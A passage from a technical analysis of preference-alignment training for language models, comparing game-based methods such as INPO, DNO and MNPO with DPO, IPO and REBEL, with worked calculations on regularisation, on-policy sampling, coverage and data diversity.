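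The change of labeller therefore added 4.8 points to INPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 and removed 2.3 points from its lead on Arena-Hard. Each of these changes is calculated from four training runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, as in the earlier calculation, the standard error is 6.2 points, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. Cycles might still have contributed a few points on AlpacaEval 2, but two-thirds of the lead there, and all of the lead on Arena-Hard, appeared without them.

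### What a game does when nothing cycles

With a scalar oracle, the game still differs from reward maximisation in how it values a better response. The standard game uses the win probability as its payoff. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds payoff from the theorem above equals $r(y)-r(y')$. With that payoff, the opponent's reward is subtracted equally from every response, so it doesn't affect which response to favour, and the game becomes ordinary reward maximisation. The choice of payoff is therefore the only difference between the two objectives when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

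Suppose there are only two responses, A and B. A beats B with probability 0.9, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β = 0.5. A's reward then exceeds B's by $\log 9=2.197$. The reward-based solution multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2.197/0.5}=81$, so the policy produces A with probability 81/82, or 0.988.

For the game, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) expresses the best-reply condition in logarithms. The Nash policy's log-odds equal the reference policy's log-odds plus 1/β times the difference between the two responses' win rates against the Nash policy. Here the reference policy's log-odds are zero. If the policy answers A with probability $p$, then A beats the policy with probability $0.9-0.4p$ and B beats it with probability $0.5-0.4p$. The difference is 0.4 for any $p$. With β = 0.5, the log-odds of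 A are therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the Nash policy answers A with probability 0.69.

The preferences, the reference policy and β are identical, and there is no cycle, yet one policy gives the worse answer 1% of the time and the other 31%. The game is more cautious because a win probability can never exceed a tie by more than 0.5, while a reward difference has no limit. Lowering the game's β removes the difference. The two policies are equal when

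$$\frac{0.4}{\beta_{\rm game}}=\frac{2.197}{0.5},$$

which gives a β of about 0.091 for the game. Alternatively, the reward-based method can copy the game's 0.69 by raising its own β to 2.75.

Comparing the methods at equal β can therefore lead an experimenter to mistake the effect of regularisation strength for a benefit of the game. If the oracle and the benchmark judge agree, the policy that stays closer to the reference policy has a lower win rate. In the example, the reward-based policy wins 69.5% of its comparisons with the reference policy, and the game's policy wins 57.6%. But if the oracle is wrong about this prompt and the judge prefers B to A 60% of the time, the game's policy wins 48.1% and the reward-based policy 45.1%. An experimenter might credit the game with three points that reward-based training would also have gained at β = 2.75.

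No single conversion factor works for every pair. The next table gives the game's β that would match a reward-based β of 0.5, for two responses and a uniform reference policy.

| Probability that A beats B | Lead in win probability over a tie | Reward difference | Matching β for the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.123 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.114 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.20 | 0.091 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 0.053 |
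| 0.999 | 0.499 | 6.91 | 0.036 |

When preference probabilities are near 0.5, the game's β should be about a quarter of the reward-based β. This ratio falls towards zero as a preference approaches certainty. INPO's default of 0.0025 therefore corresponds to a reward-based β of at least 0.01, and of about 0.014 if typical preference probabilities are near 0.9.

If a reward model's labels always favour the higher-scoring response, no β matches them, because the preference probability is 1 and the Bradley-Terry reward difference is infinite. An exact DPO fit would put all its probability on the top-scoring response at any β, so in practice the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves. With the same labels, a response's payoff in INPO is its win rate, which becomes the share of the current policy's responses that score lower. If a tie counts as half a win, four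 equally likely responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 20 have payoffs of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The top response would have the same payoff with a score of 4, which helps if the 20 is an error by the reward model.

Matching β as closely as possible still leaves some differences between the two methods. For example, a third response, C, might lose to B 90% of the time and to A 98.8% of the time. With a β of 0.5 for the reward-based method and 0.091 for the game, both policies answer A about 98% of the time. But the game's policy answers C 0.44% of the time and the reward-based policy 0.015%, a ratio of about 30. B and C both nearly always lose to A, so their win rates hardly differ and the game favours B over C only weakly. On a benchmark that agrees with the oracle, answering C more often puts the game at a small disadvantage.

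Bounded payoffs are more useful when labels are scarce. Suppose a dataset contains ten comparisons of A with B, and A's true win probability is 0.9. All ten labels will favour A about 35% of the time. The fitted reward difference is then infinite, and the reward-based policy never answers B at any β. In the game, the estimated win probability rises only from 0.9 to 1, and at a β of 0.091 the policy's probability of answering A rises from 98.8% to 99.6%.

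IPO's squared-error loss also sets a finite target for each pair, so it provides this protection without a game. If bounded payoffs were the main cause of INPO's lead, online IPO should beat online DPO by a similar amount. But online DPO did slightly better in the language-model experiments of Tiapkin and colleagues, which used a pairwise model as the labeller. One experiment on a different base model doesn't rule out the explanation, but it gives no sign of an advantage as large as INPO's leads of 9.3 and 14.1 points over iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

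## Measuring the effect of on-policy sampling

INPO, SPPO and most other game methods train on responses that the current model has just produced. Reward-based methods can too, and iterative DPO does. So on-policy sampling cannot explain INPO's leads over iterative DPO in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where both methods sampled eight fresh responses per prompt. But it could explain other published gains, because DNO's baseline was DPO on a fixed dataset, and XPO takes half its responses from the reference policy while INPO takes none.

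Fresh responses help because the most useful comparisons change as the policy improves. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time, a good one 9% of the time and otherwise a poor one. Among 20,000 pairs from this policy, about 36 compare an excellent response with a good one. If training raises the rates of excellent and good responses to 10% and 50%, a new batch of the same size contains about 2,000 such comparisons. A fixed dataset still has 36, and most of its labels concern poor responses, which the policy now gives less often.

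Live sampling also exposes new mistakes. If training makes a kind of bad response more likely and the dataset has no examples of it, no label will penalise it. Live sampling soon produces an example, which the labeller can reject.

### The coverage improvement principle

Kim and colleagues turn this intuition into a convergence theorem for DPO. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that each response has $d$ known features, collected in a vector φ. The policies have the linear softmax form

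$$\pi_\theta(y)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(y)\big),$$

where the parameters θ lie within a distance $R$ of zero, and one choice, $\theta^*$, gives the optimal policy. In each round the learner draws $n$ pairs from its current policy and fits DPO to that batch alone. The anchor is always the original reference policy, and the loss has no exploration term.

Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy whose parameters are within $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the target, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the next one is within $r_{k+1}$, where

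$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d^2}{v\,\beta^2 n}\;C(r_k)\,\ln\frac{9\beta Rn}{\delta}.$$

Distances here are sums of absolute differences between parameters, and $v$ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction under the optimal policy. The bound applies once $n$ is large enough that $r_{k+1}$ is at most $R$ and at most $1/(2\beta)$.

When every round uses the same batch size, only $C(r_k)$ changes between rounds. A policy closer to the target covers it better, so its samples give a more accurate fit, which brings the next policy even closer. An offline learner doesn't get this benefit because its coverage stays at the initial value however much its policy improves.

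The process has to start, however, and the first batch comes from the reference policy. To shrink the distance by a factor η in each of $K$ rounds, the batch size must satisfy

$$n\gtrsim\frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d^2}{v\,\eta^2}\;C(R)\,\ln\frac{9\beta RKn}{\delta}.$$

Above this threshold, the distance falls geometrically until it reaches a floor set by label noise. If β is about $1/R$, that floor is roughly $R/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

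For the offline side, Kim and colleagues construct a hard problem in which the target gives all $d$ responses similar probabilities but the reference policy strongly favours one. Any method that learns only from pairs drawn from this reference policy needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to come within ε of the target. On-policy DPO needs about

$$\max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C(R)\ln\frac R\varepsilon\Big\},$$

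again ignoring logarithmic factors on the first term. Kim and colleagues present the contrast as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ against $1/\varepsilon^2$. That is accurate for the cost of poor coverage, but the on-policy total still contains a $1/\varepsilon^2$ term.

### A worked example

This example assumes $R=10$, β = 0.1 and an initial coverage of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is its order of magnitude in the hard problem. The hidden constants are set to 1. To reach ε = 0.1, an offline learner needs 2.2 million pairs, while an on-policy learner needs five rounds of 22,000, or 110,000 in total. For ε = 0.01, the offline learner needs 220 million pairs. The on-policy learner needs seven rounds of a million pairs, because label noise now requires more pairs per round than coverage does.

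The saving is therefore 20-fold in the first case and about 30-fold in the second. It cannot exceed $C(R)/R^2$, which is 220 here, because both totals eventually grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

In either case, the first round needs at least 22,000 pairs from the reference policy. With only 5,000 pairs per round, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many rounds follow. On-policy sampling makes progress faster once the learner has enough data to start, but it does not remove the obstacle in the lower bounds described earlier, where the reference policy almost never produces the good response.

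Later batches need not all be the same size. Kim and colleagues show that if coverage worsens fast enough with distance from the target, a large first batch, shrinking middle batches and a large final batch are enough. At ε = 0.01, the total would be on the order of one million pairs instead of seven million.

These figures leave out the explicit constants, which are large. Including them, the threshold is about nine trillion pairs for ten features, $v=0.1$, η = 1/2 and δ = 5%. Weaker regularisation raises the threshold further. If β is still $1/R$, the worst-case coverage is about 485 million at β = 0.05 and $e^{400}$ at INPO's default of 0.0025. The theorem shows why fresh samples can help, but not how much they will help a particular language model.

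Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler whose data requirement does not depend on the initial coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half comes from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen before training so that the features vary as evenly as possible. Two rounds of about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs then suffice, under a measure of error that weights each direction by its variance under the optimal policy. Well-chosen offline data can therefore provide part of the benefit of live sampling. However, finding the fixed distribution requires a calculation over every possible response to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model.

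### The effect on language models

Kim and colleagues first tested DPO on summarisation, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. The on-policy version ran for five rounds, and the control made five passes over the first round's data. On average over five runs, the on-policy version beat the starting model clearly more often than the control did, with gpt-5-mini as the judge. The control stopped improving or got worse after its first pass.

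They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM as the labeller. Besides DPO, they ran three methods that learn from the reward model's scores. Preference distillation replaces the sampled labels with win probabilities calculated from the scores. REBEL fits differences in reward by squared error and anchors each round to the previous policy. Calibrated distillation corrects REBEL by subtracting a multiple of the reward the policy has already absorbed. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0.

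| Method | Fixed data | Live, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Calibrated distillation | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

Live sampling added 4.2 points to DPO's final score, or 2.4 points without the length adjustment. The gain appeared after the first round, as the coverage argument predicts. But the live version also used more labelled data, because it got a newly labelled batch each round while the fixed-data version made three passes over one dataset. In the summarisation experiment, the live version received five times as many labelled pairs as its control. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra labels rather than from live sampling.

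If each chat score comes from one run, the 4.2-point gap is also less than one standard error under the pessimistic single-run noise estimate used earlier. But the advantages of 7.5 points for preference distillation and 9.0 points for REBEL make chance a less likely explanation.

This effect is large enough to change how we read some of the game-based results. DNO led offline DPO by 3.1 points on the same benchmark, about as much as DPO gained here from on-policy sampling alone. INPO led XPO by 5.1 to 6.6 points, only slightly more. Neither lead is good evidence that the game formulation helps until a DPO run with the same on-policy sampling fails to match it.

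### The controlled comparisons of 2024

Two years earlier, several groups had tried to find out why online training beat offline training. The cleanest experiment came from Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both versions and changed only the source of the responses. The policies had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement, both to label the offline dataset and to evaluate the final policies. The online version took its labels from a smaller preference model trained on that dataset, so it had no extra information about the true preferences.

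Online training did better than offline training on four datasets, even though the offline version's learning rate, regularisation and training length were chosen by a search. Online training won more often at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its best checkpoint was also better.

Tang and colleagues then tested explanations one at a time. To check whether the live version did better because it saw more varied responses, they saved all its data, shuffled it and trained an offline policy on it. This barely helped on most tasks, although on Chat Arena data the offline policy came close to the live one. Better responses didn't help much either, as offline training improved only slightly on the starting model when both responses in every pair came from the final live policy. Pairs that included a response from the starting model worked better, apparently because the learner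 could already produce similar responses.

Accuracy at ranking responses did not predict the quality of the responses a policy wrote. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the fixed dataset correctly and live policies only about half, yet the live policies wrote better responses. This gap in quality persisted at 3 and 11 billion parameters. But as the policies grew, those trained on the shuffled log came closer to the live policies' performance on two of three tasks. With a different loss, which only raises the probability of the winning response, training on the shuffled log matched live training. The evidence against data coverage as the explanation for the gap was therefore strongest for small models trained with IPO.

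Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied how out of date the samples were by changing how many they drew at a time. With the number of pairs per gradient step fixed, larger batches meant that later steps used responses from an older policy. Fresher samples gave better results in a synthetic task where the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the reference policy rarely gave. Freshness made almost no difference in another synthetic task, where the reward favoured responses of average length. Fresher samples also helped in a more realistic experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

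Reusing samples for several updates was less harmful than training on samples from an older version of the policy. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for training against a reward model, did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Training on the best of several responses improved with a second update but got worse with many more. The difference is probably because PPO discards samples that have become too unlikely under the current policy.

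A third study, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), separated the effect of fresh responses from that of fresh labels. It points out that offline DPO enforces its KL penalty only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose that the reference policy gives only responses A and B, and that DPO underestimates both rewards by 0.01. At β = 0.1, DPO then gives A and B $e^{-0.1}$ times their correct probabilities, which leaves 9.5% for a third response that the reference policy never gives. The KL divergence is therefore infinite, even though the fit to the data is almost perfect.

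Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs data covering every policy it might produce. Reward-based training with on-policy samples only needs data covering policies within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy, where $R'$ bounds the learned reward. At $\beta = 0.0025$ and $R' = 1$, that limit is 800, which is so large that even the weaker requirement is very demanding.

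HyPO runs DPO on a fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty calculated on unlabelled samples that the model generates during training. In summarisation experiments with three training runs, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a model twice that size. Only the second gain passes the threshold for three runs. The KL divergence fell by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with only the last four layers trained, HyPO scored 30.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 28.4. Part of the benefit of on-policy sampling may therefore come from better control of the policy, without any new preference information.

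Kim and colleagues confirmed the advantage of live sampling on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2026 and changed the theoretical account by letting coverage improve during training. Their account does not fully explain the shuffled-log result, though. In their setting, an exact DPO fit depends on which pairs the data contain and not on their order, so a learner with the whole log should do about as well as the live run that produced it. Tang and colleagues usually found that it did not, perhaps because a neural network takes a limited number of gradient steps and the result depends on the path training takes.

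### When repeated sampling causes trouble

A policy that trains on its own output can also reinforce its mistakes. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a loop in which each round solves the IPO problem exactly:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\mu_t)/\beta\big).$$

The sampler $\mu_t$ takes a share λ of its responses from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The anchor gives weight α to the current policy and the rest to the reference policy.

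In a three-response cycle where each win has probability $\frac12+a$, with the reference policy and the fixed source both equal mixes, the loop moves away from the equilibrium and keeps oscillating if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

For the 90% cycle, the threshold is β = 0.23, as before, when the anchor is fixed and all samples are live. Drawing half of the samples from the fixed source lowers the threshold to 0.12. Giving the current policy 90% of the weight in the anchor raises the threshold to 0.53. If the current policy is the only anchor, any amount of live sampling makes the loop unstable.

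INPO's exact update has the same form, with the step size in place of $1/\beta$ and α equal to one minus the product of β and the step size. At the default settings, α is two thirds and the step size is about 133, so a cycle in which each response beats the next only 51% of the time would be enough to cause oscillation. But real training stops far short of the exact update, and in Nan and colleagues' experiments the labels could not form cycles.

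When preferences contain no cycles, the policy can lose variety. Chen and colleagues assume that preferences follow a ranking and are stronger the further apart two responses are in it. If the anchor is always the current policy, the loop converges to a policy that gives only the top response. This happens because the anchor keeps changing, and it would happen even if the samples came from a fixed source. If the anchor is fixed at the reference policy and samples come only from the current policy, any policy at which the loop settles is the Nash policy of the regularised game, so any concentration on a few responses results from the objective.

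Kim and colleagues make the same objection to REBEL. Since each round starts from the previous round's policy, $K$ exact rounds at constant β have the same effect as one round at $\beta/K$. They attribute REBEL's decline after round 3 to this shrinking effective β. The evidence is weak, because the decline is only 0.9 points, and REBEL's recommended schedule uses β = $10^{-6}$ in the first round and 0.01 in the last three, so the first round outweighs all the others combined in the exact formula.

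Chen and colleagues checked their predictions on 118 cyclic and 4,924 ranked sets of preferences among four responses, which they built from human ratings. Higher values of α and $\lambda/\beta$ produced stronger oscillation in the cyclic sets and less variety in the ranked sets. They iterated the formula for 3,000 rounds and trained no language model. The 118 cycles are also weak evidence of how common cycles are, since they picked a rating criterion at random for each pair.

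Over-optimisation is the better-documented risk for language models. Tang and colleagues found that win rates rose and then fell as policies moved away from the starting model, in both live and offline training. The preference model that labelled the live samples became less accurate as those samples drifted from its training data. A developer can track these problems by recording the policy's entropy and its KL divergence from the reference policy, and by having an independent judge compare saved checkpoints. If round 3 beats round 2 and round 2 beats round 1, but round 1 beats round 3, the policy may be cycling.

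### The replay test

Tang and colleagues' shuffled log is the basis of a test that other developers can run. It compares three versions of training with the same loss, starting model, prompts, labeller, β, batch size and number of gradient steps:

- **Fixed data.** The starting model writes all the responses before training begins.
- **Shuffled replay.** The policy trains on the saved pairs and labels from a live run, in random order.
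- **Live sampling.** The current policy writes each new batch.

All three should use the same number of labelled pairs. Reusing the first live batch as the fixed dataset, as Kim and colleagues did for summarisation, mixes the effect of sampling with the effect of extra labels.

The log must be shuffled, because a policy that starts from the same model and reads the log in its original order makes the same updates as the live run and must get the same result. Replaying the log in order is still a useful check on the software. Tang and colleagues matched the training statistics to within about 0.1% for most of training, but only after they had saved the exact tokens. Saving only the text, or losing one or two batches, made the learning curves diverge sharply.

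DPO with a fixed reference policy is the best loss to start with. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, its exact solution is the same for all three versions, so any difference comes from learning. The labeller should draw each winner at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability, because an exact DPO fit has no finite solution if the higher-scoring response always wins. IPO is harder to interpret because its solution depends on which policy generated the responses. Chen and colleagues show that for some preferences with a consistent ranking, changing the sampler can move the best response to any rank except last. INPO is even less suitable because its derivation requires every pair to come from the policy at the start of the current round, and shuffling violates that requirement.

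| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| All three perform alike | Sampling is not responsible for the gain |
| Replay matches live, and both beat fixed data | The gain comes from the responses that the live run found, and their order doesn't matter |
| Live beats replay, and replay is no better than fixed data | The responses help only while they match the current policy |
| Live beats replay, and replay beats fixed data | Both the responses and their timing contribute |
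| Live falls below replay or fixed data | Live training has become unstable or is exploiting errors in the labeller |

Two further comparisons make the result more specific. Adding HyPO's unlabelled KL penalty to the fixed-data version shows how much of the gain comes from controlling the policy, and shuffling the log only within short stretches shows how fresh the samples need to be. Tang and colleagues found that a little shuffling did no harm, so a developer may be able to sample in larger, more efficient batches.

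Each version needs its own search over learning rates, and scores should be compared both at equal KL divergence and after equal training. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, a gap of 4.2 points needs about six runs per version to be significant at the 5% level. Each live run should supply the log for one replay, so that the result does not depend on a single lucky stream of data.

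## Measuring the effect of data diversity

On-policy sampling usually collects more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains, because each version of the policy produces slightly different text. Some of the gain from on-policy sampling could therefore come from variety. Variety could also explain some of the gain from game-based methods that add opponents, teachers or reward models along with a new loss. To isolate its effect, an experimenter has to hold constant both the quantity of data (the number of labelled pairs) and its quality (how good the responses are and how accurate the labels are).

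Papers often group these properties together. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, divides data quality into heterogeneity, distinguishability and noise, so it counts differences between labellers, the size of preference gaps and labelling errors all as quality. Yet quantity, quality and variety can move in opposite directions. Adding responses from a weak model increases variety but lowers average quality. Drawing sixteen responses per prompt instead of eight increases quantity, may add variety, and improves the best response available for training.

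### Four kinds of diversity

Prompt diversity is the range of tasks in the data. A developer can sort the prompts into clusters by topic and calculate the effective number of clusters,

$$N_{\rm eff}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of prompts in cluster $i$. Ten equal clusters give 10. If one cluster holds 91% of the prompts and nine others hold 1% each, the result is 1.6. The measure misses whether the prompts lead to useful comparisons. Questions on a hundred topics teach the policy nothing if it answers each of them the same way every time.

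The number of responses per prompt is a poor measure of response diversity, since eight samples can be nearly identical. Nan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9, and both settings reduce variety. A better measure is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $zz^\top$, where $z$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in a pair. This eigenvalue measures how much the pairs differ in the direction where they differ least. It depends on the features, which for a language model usually come from a hidden layer or a separate embedding model. Gibberish also raises it, because gibberish differs from ordinary text in many directions.

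Opponents are usefully diverse only if they change which responses win, or by how much. One can measure this by comparing each response's win rates against different opponents. Suppose a Bradley-Terry reward model gives two responses scores of 4 and 6. Against an opponent whose responses all score 5, they win 27% and 73% of the time. Against a weak opponent whose responses all score 0, they win 98.2% and 99.8% of the time, so the comparison barely distinguishes between them. With a single scalar reward model, no opponent can reverse their order, so extra opponents can only change the strength of the preference. The measure does not cover opponents outside the chosen set, which may include the one that would exploit the policy most.

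The natural measure of labeller diversity is how often two labellers disagree, but noise inflates it. If two people share preferences and each picks the better response 80% of the time, they disagree on 32% of pairs. The developer should therefore also measure how often each labeller disagrees with their own earlier answers. Comparing the two rates still misses biases that all the labellers share. Stable disagreement can produce cyclic preferences in the pooled labels, but it matters even without cycles. The survey describes EM-DPO, for instance, which learns what types of preference exist among labellers and a response strategy for each type.

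### Why varied comparisons help

Suppose that the reward of a response is

$$r(y)=\theta_1\cdot\text{accuracy}+\theta_2\cdot\text{brevity},$$

and that both weights are really 0.2. A developer has 1,000 labelled pairs. In each pair, one response is more accurate by one unit, but the two hardly differ in brevity. The more accurate response is 0.05 units briefer in half of the pairs and 0.05 units less brief in the other half.

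The preference probabilities are close to one half, so each label adds about $\frac14 zz^\top$ to the information about the weights. Over all the labels, the information totals 250 for accuracy and 0.625 for brevity. The standard error of a weight is one over the square root of its information, which gives 0.06 for accuracy and 1.26 for brevity. The estimated brevity weight has the wrong sign 44% of the time.

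Now suppose that 500 pairs differ by one unit in accuracy alone and the other 500 by one unit in brevity alone. Both weights then have a standard error of 0.09, and the brevity weight has the wrong sign only 1.3% of the time. We would need 200,000 of the near-identical pairs to estimate the brevity weight this precisely.

The lack of variation in brevity does no harm until training changes how brief the policy's responses are. If training rewards brevity using a weight with the wrong sign, the policy will move towards responses whose estimated rewards are least accurate. Coverage measures this problem. If pairs from the target policy differed by a full unit in brevity, the coverage coefficient of Kim and colleagues would be at least 400 for the first dataset. Collecting varied data on brevity would waste labels if the target policy's responses never differed in brevity.

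Reward margins cannot reveal this difference between the datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues that preference data affect DPO only through the distribution of log-likelihood margins between chosen and rejected responses. This is true if we consider how the margins change with every parameter of the model. But under a single reward model, both datasets in the example have nearly the same distribution of margins, with every margin between 0.19 and 0.21.

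### Choosing informative pairs in advance

The hybrid sampler of Kim and colleagues, described in the previous section, fills in missing directions with pairs chosen before training. They call the fixed distribution behind half of each batch a preferential G-optimal design. G-optimal design is an older idea from statistics: choose the measurements so that the largest prediction error is as small as possible. For a single prompt, the design is the distribution π that minimises

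$$\max_y\;\big(\phi(y)-\bar\phi_\pi\big)^\top V_\pi^{-1}\big(\phi(y)-\bar\phi_\pi\big),$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector under π and $V_\pi$ is the covariance of the features. The expression is large if some response differs from the average in a direction that π rarely samples. Its smallest possible value is $d$, the number of features.

For example, three responses might have a single feature with values 0, 0.5 and 1. The optimal design samples the first and last responses with probability 0.5 each, which lowers the expression to 1. For a reference policy that gives the first response 98% of the time and the other two 1% each, the value is 79. Predicting the reward of the last response equally well would therefore take roughly 79 times as many pairs from the reference policy. The optimal design is more informative even though it uses only two of the three responses,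 so counting distinct responses would rank the two samplers in the wrong order.

With many prompts, the algorithm first finds the optimal distribution over responses for each prompt and subtracts that distribution's average features, because comparisons within a prompt give information only about differences. It then uses the centred features to find an optimal distribution over all combinations of prompt and response. It keeps only the prompt frequencies from this second distribution and draws each prompt's responses from the distribution found in the first step. The largest value of the expression is then at most $d^2$, or 100 for ten features. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a better choice of prompts could reduce it to the order of $d$.

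The two halves of the batch serve different purposes. In the first round, the designed pairs measure every direction, so the policy trained on them already covers the target well. In the second round, samples from that policy measure the directions in which the target's responses vary. Diversity has been shown to improve learning in this setting, which has linear features and Bradley-Terry labels, and it plausibly does so for a language model with unknown features.

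Sampling too evenly can also slow convergence. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) compares the convergence of DPO under different samplers, assuming exact gradients. Uniform sampling, which draws every possible response equally often, converges linearly, so the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The paper's online sampler converges quadratically, so the error is roughly squared at each step once it is small. An error of 0.1 would fall to 0.0125 after three steps of halving, and to $10^{-8}$ after three steps of squaring.

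This advantage comes from which pairs receive the most weight during optimisation. It cannot come from better estimates of a neglected direction, because exact gradients remove label noise. Shi, Zhou and Du adapted the sampler for language models using posterior distributions and logit mixing, a way of combining the token scores of different models. They report an improvement of more than 7.4% over ordinary DPO on Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset. The experiment supports choosing pairs carefully, but not necessarily making them as varied as possible.

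### MNPO's additional opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues credit MNPO's results partly to competition against a population of opponents, and tested this by changing the number of players. In the version that uses past checkpoints, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 53.3 with one player, 54.3 with two, 57.3 with three and 57.4 with four. With one player there is no opponent, so the loss contains no earlier policy.

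These runs do not test the effect of a wider pool of responses. The first round used the responses supplied with the dataset, and in later rounds only the current policy wrote responses. The older checkpoints served only as anchors, so they could affect the variety of responses only by changing the policy that wrote the next batch.

A three-round run has one earlier policy available in the first round, two in the second and three in the third. Adding a fourth player therefore changes only the last update, which may be why it added just 0.15 points.

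Going from two players to three raised the score by 2.9 points, but it also added a weight to tune, which increased the number of combinations searched from six to 36. The number of players is also a weak predictor of the score across methods. Wu, Huang and colleagues classify SPPO as a two-player method and INPO as a three-player method, yet they scored almost the same.

A second experiment changed the source of the opponents. Each policy had its own reward model, and its opponents were the other policies, trained on different reward models. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores. Each score in the one-opponent column is an average over the two possible opponents.

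| Policy's own reward model | One opponent | Two opponents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 55.4 | 57.6 | 2.2 |
| Skywork | 54.3 | 56.0 | 1.8 |
| Athene | 55.7 | 59.6 | 3.9 |

All three policies improved, so chance is a less plausible explanation than it would be for a single gain. But the other reward models influenced each policy only through the log-probabilities of the policies trained with them, and added no responses or labels to that policy's data.

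The comparison is more direct with ArmoRM, which also labelled the pairs for the version with past checkpoints. Replacing the past checkpoints with two policies trained on other reward models raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 57.3 to 57.6 and the MT-Bench score from 7.03 to 7.52, but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 52.3 to 50.9. With only one such policy as an opponent, the AlpacaEval 2 score was lower than with past checkpoints. Opponents with different preferences therefore showed no consistent advantage.

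Both ablations report only AlpacaEval 2 scores, not duality gaps, so they also don't show whether adding players brought the policy closer to an equilibrium. Opponent diversity is a plausible cause of MNPO's gains, but so are stronger anchoring and more tuning.

### DNO's mixture of teacher and student

DNO varied the responses themselves. For each prompt, Rosset and colleagues took five responses from the student (the policy in training) and one from the teacher (GPT-4-Turbo). GPT-4-Turbo scored all six on a six-point scale. Only responses that scored 5 or 6 could be winners. The loser had to score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner came from the student. Rosset and colleagues also mixed in some pairs from earlier rounds, but the table counts only the new pairs.

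| Round | Teacher beats student | Student beats teacher | Student beats student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
| 2 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

The teacher's role changed during training. It supplied half of the winning responses in the first round but only 14% in the third, when 78% of the pairs still included one of its answers, usually as the losing response. A single label such as "mixed teacher and student data" does not show this change.

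Two variants restricted the mixture. DNO-Restrictive kept only pairs in which the teacher's answer won. SPIN, which uses no preference labels, always treated the teacher's answer as the winner. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates after three rounds.

| Method | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 16.1 | 16.2 | 1,922 | 7.55 |
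| DNO-Restrictive | 19.2 | 21.6 | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| DNO | 25.0 | 22.6 | 2,228 | 7.48 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that it is essential to include pairs in which the student beats the teacher. The raw win rates support this conclusion, since DNO scores 5.8 points higher than DNO-Restrictive. Adjusting for length reduces the gap to 1.0 point, which is smaller than the likely error from sampling prompts. DNO also had about three times as many new pairs (214,000 against 70,000), so even the remaining gap may reflect the amount of data rather than its diversity.

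Label accuracy seems to have mattered more. SPIN and DNO-Restrictive both used the teacher's answers as winners, but DNO-Restrictive left out pairs in which GPT-4-Turbo preferred the student's answer. By the third round, this left it with 9,900 new pairs, whereas SPIN's rule would create about 100,000. DNO-Restrictive still scored 5.4 points higher than SPIN after the length adjustment, although SPIN did slightly better on MT-Bench. None of the variants removed the teacher's answers, so we cannot tell from these experiments what this second source of responses contributed.

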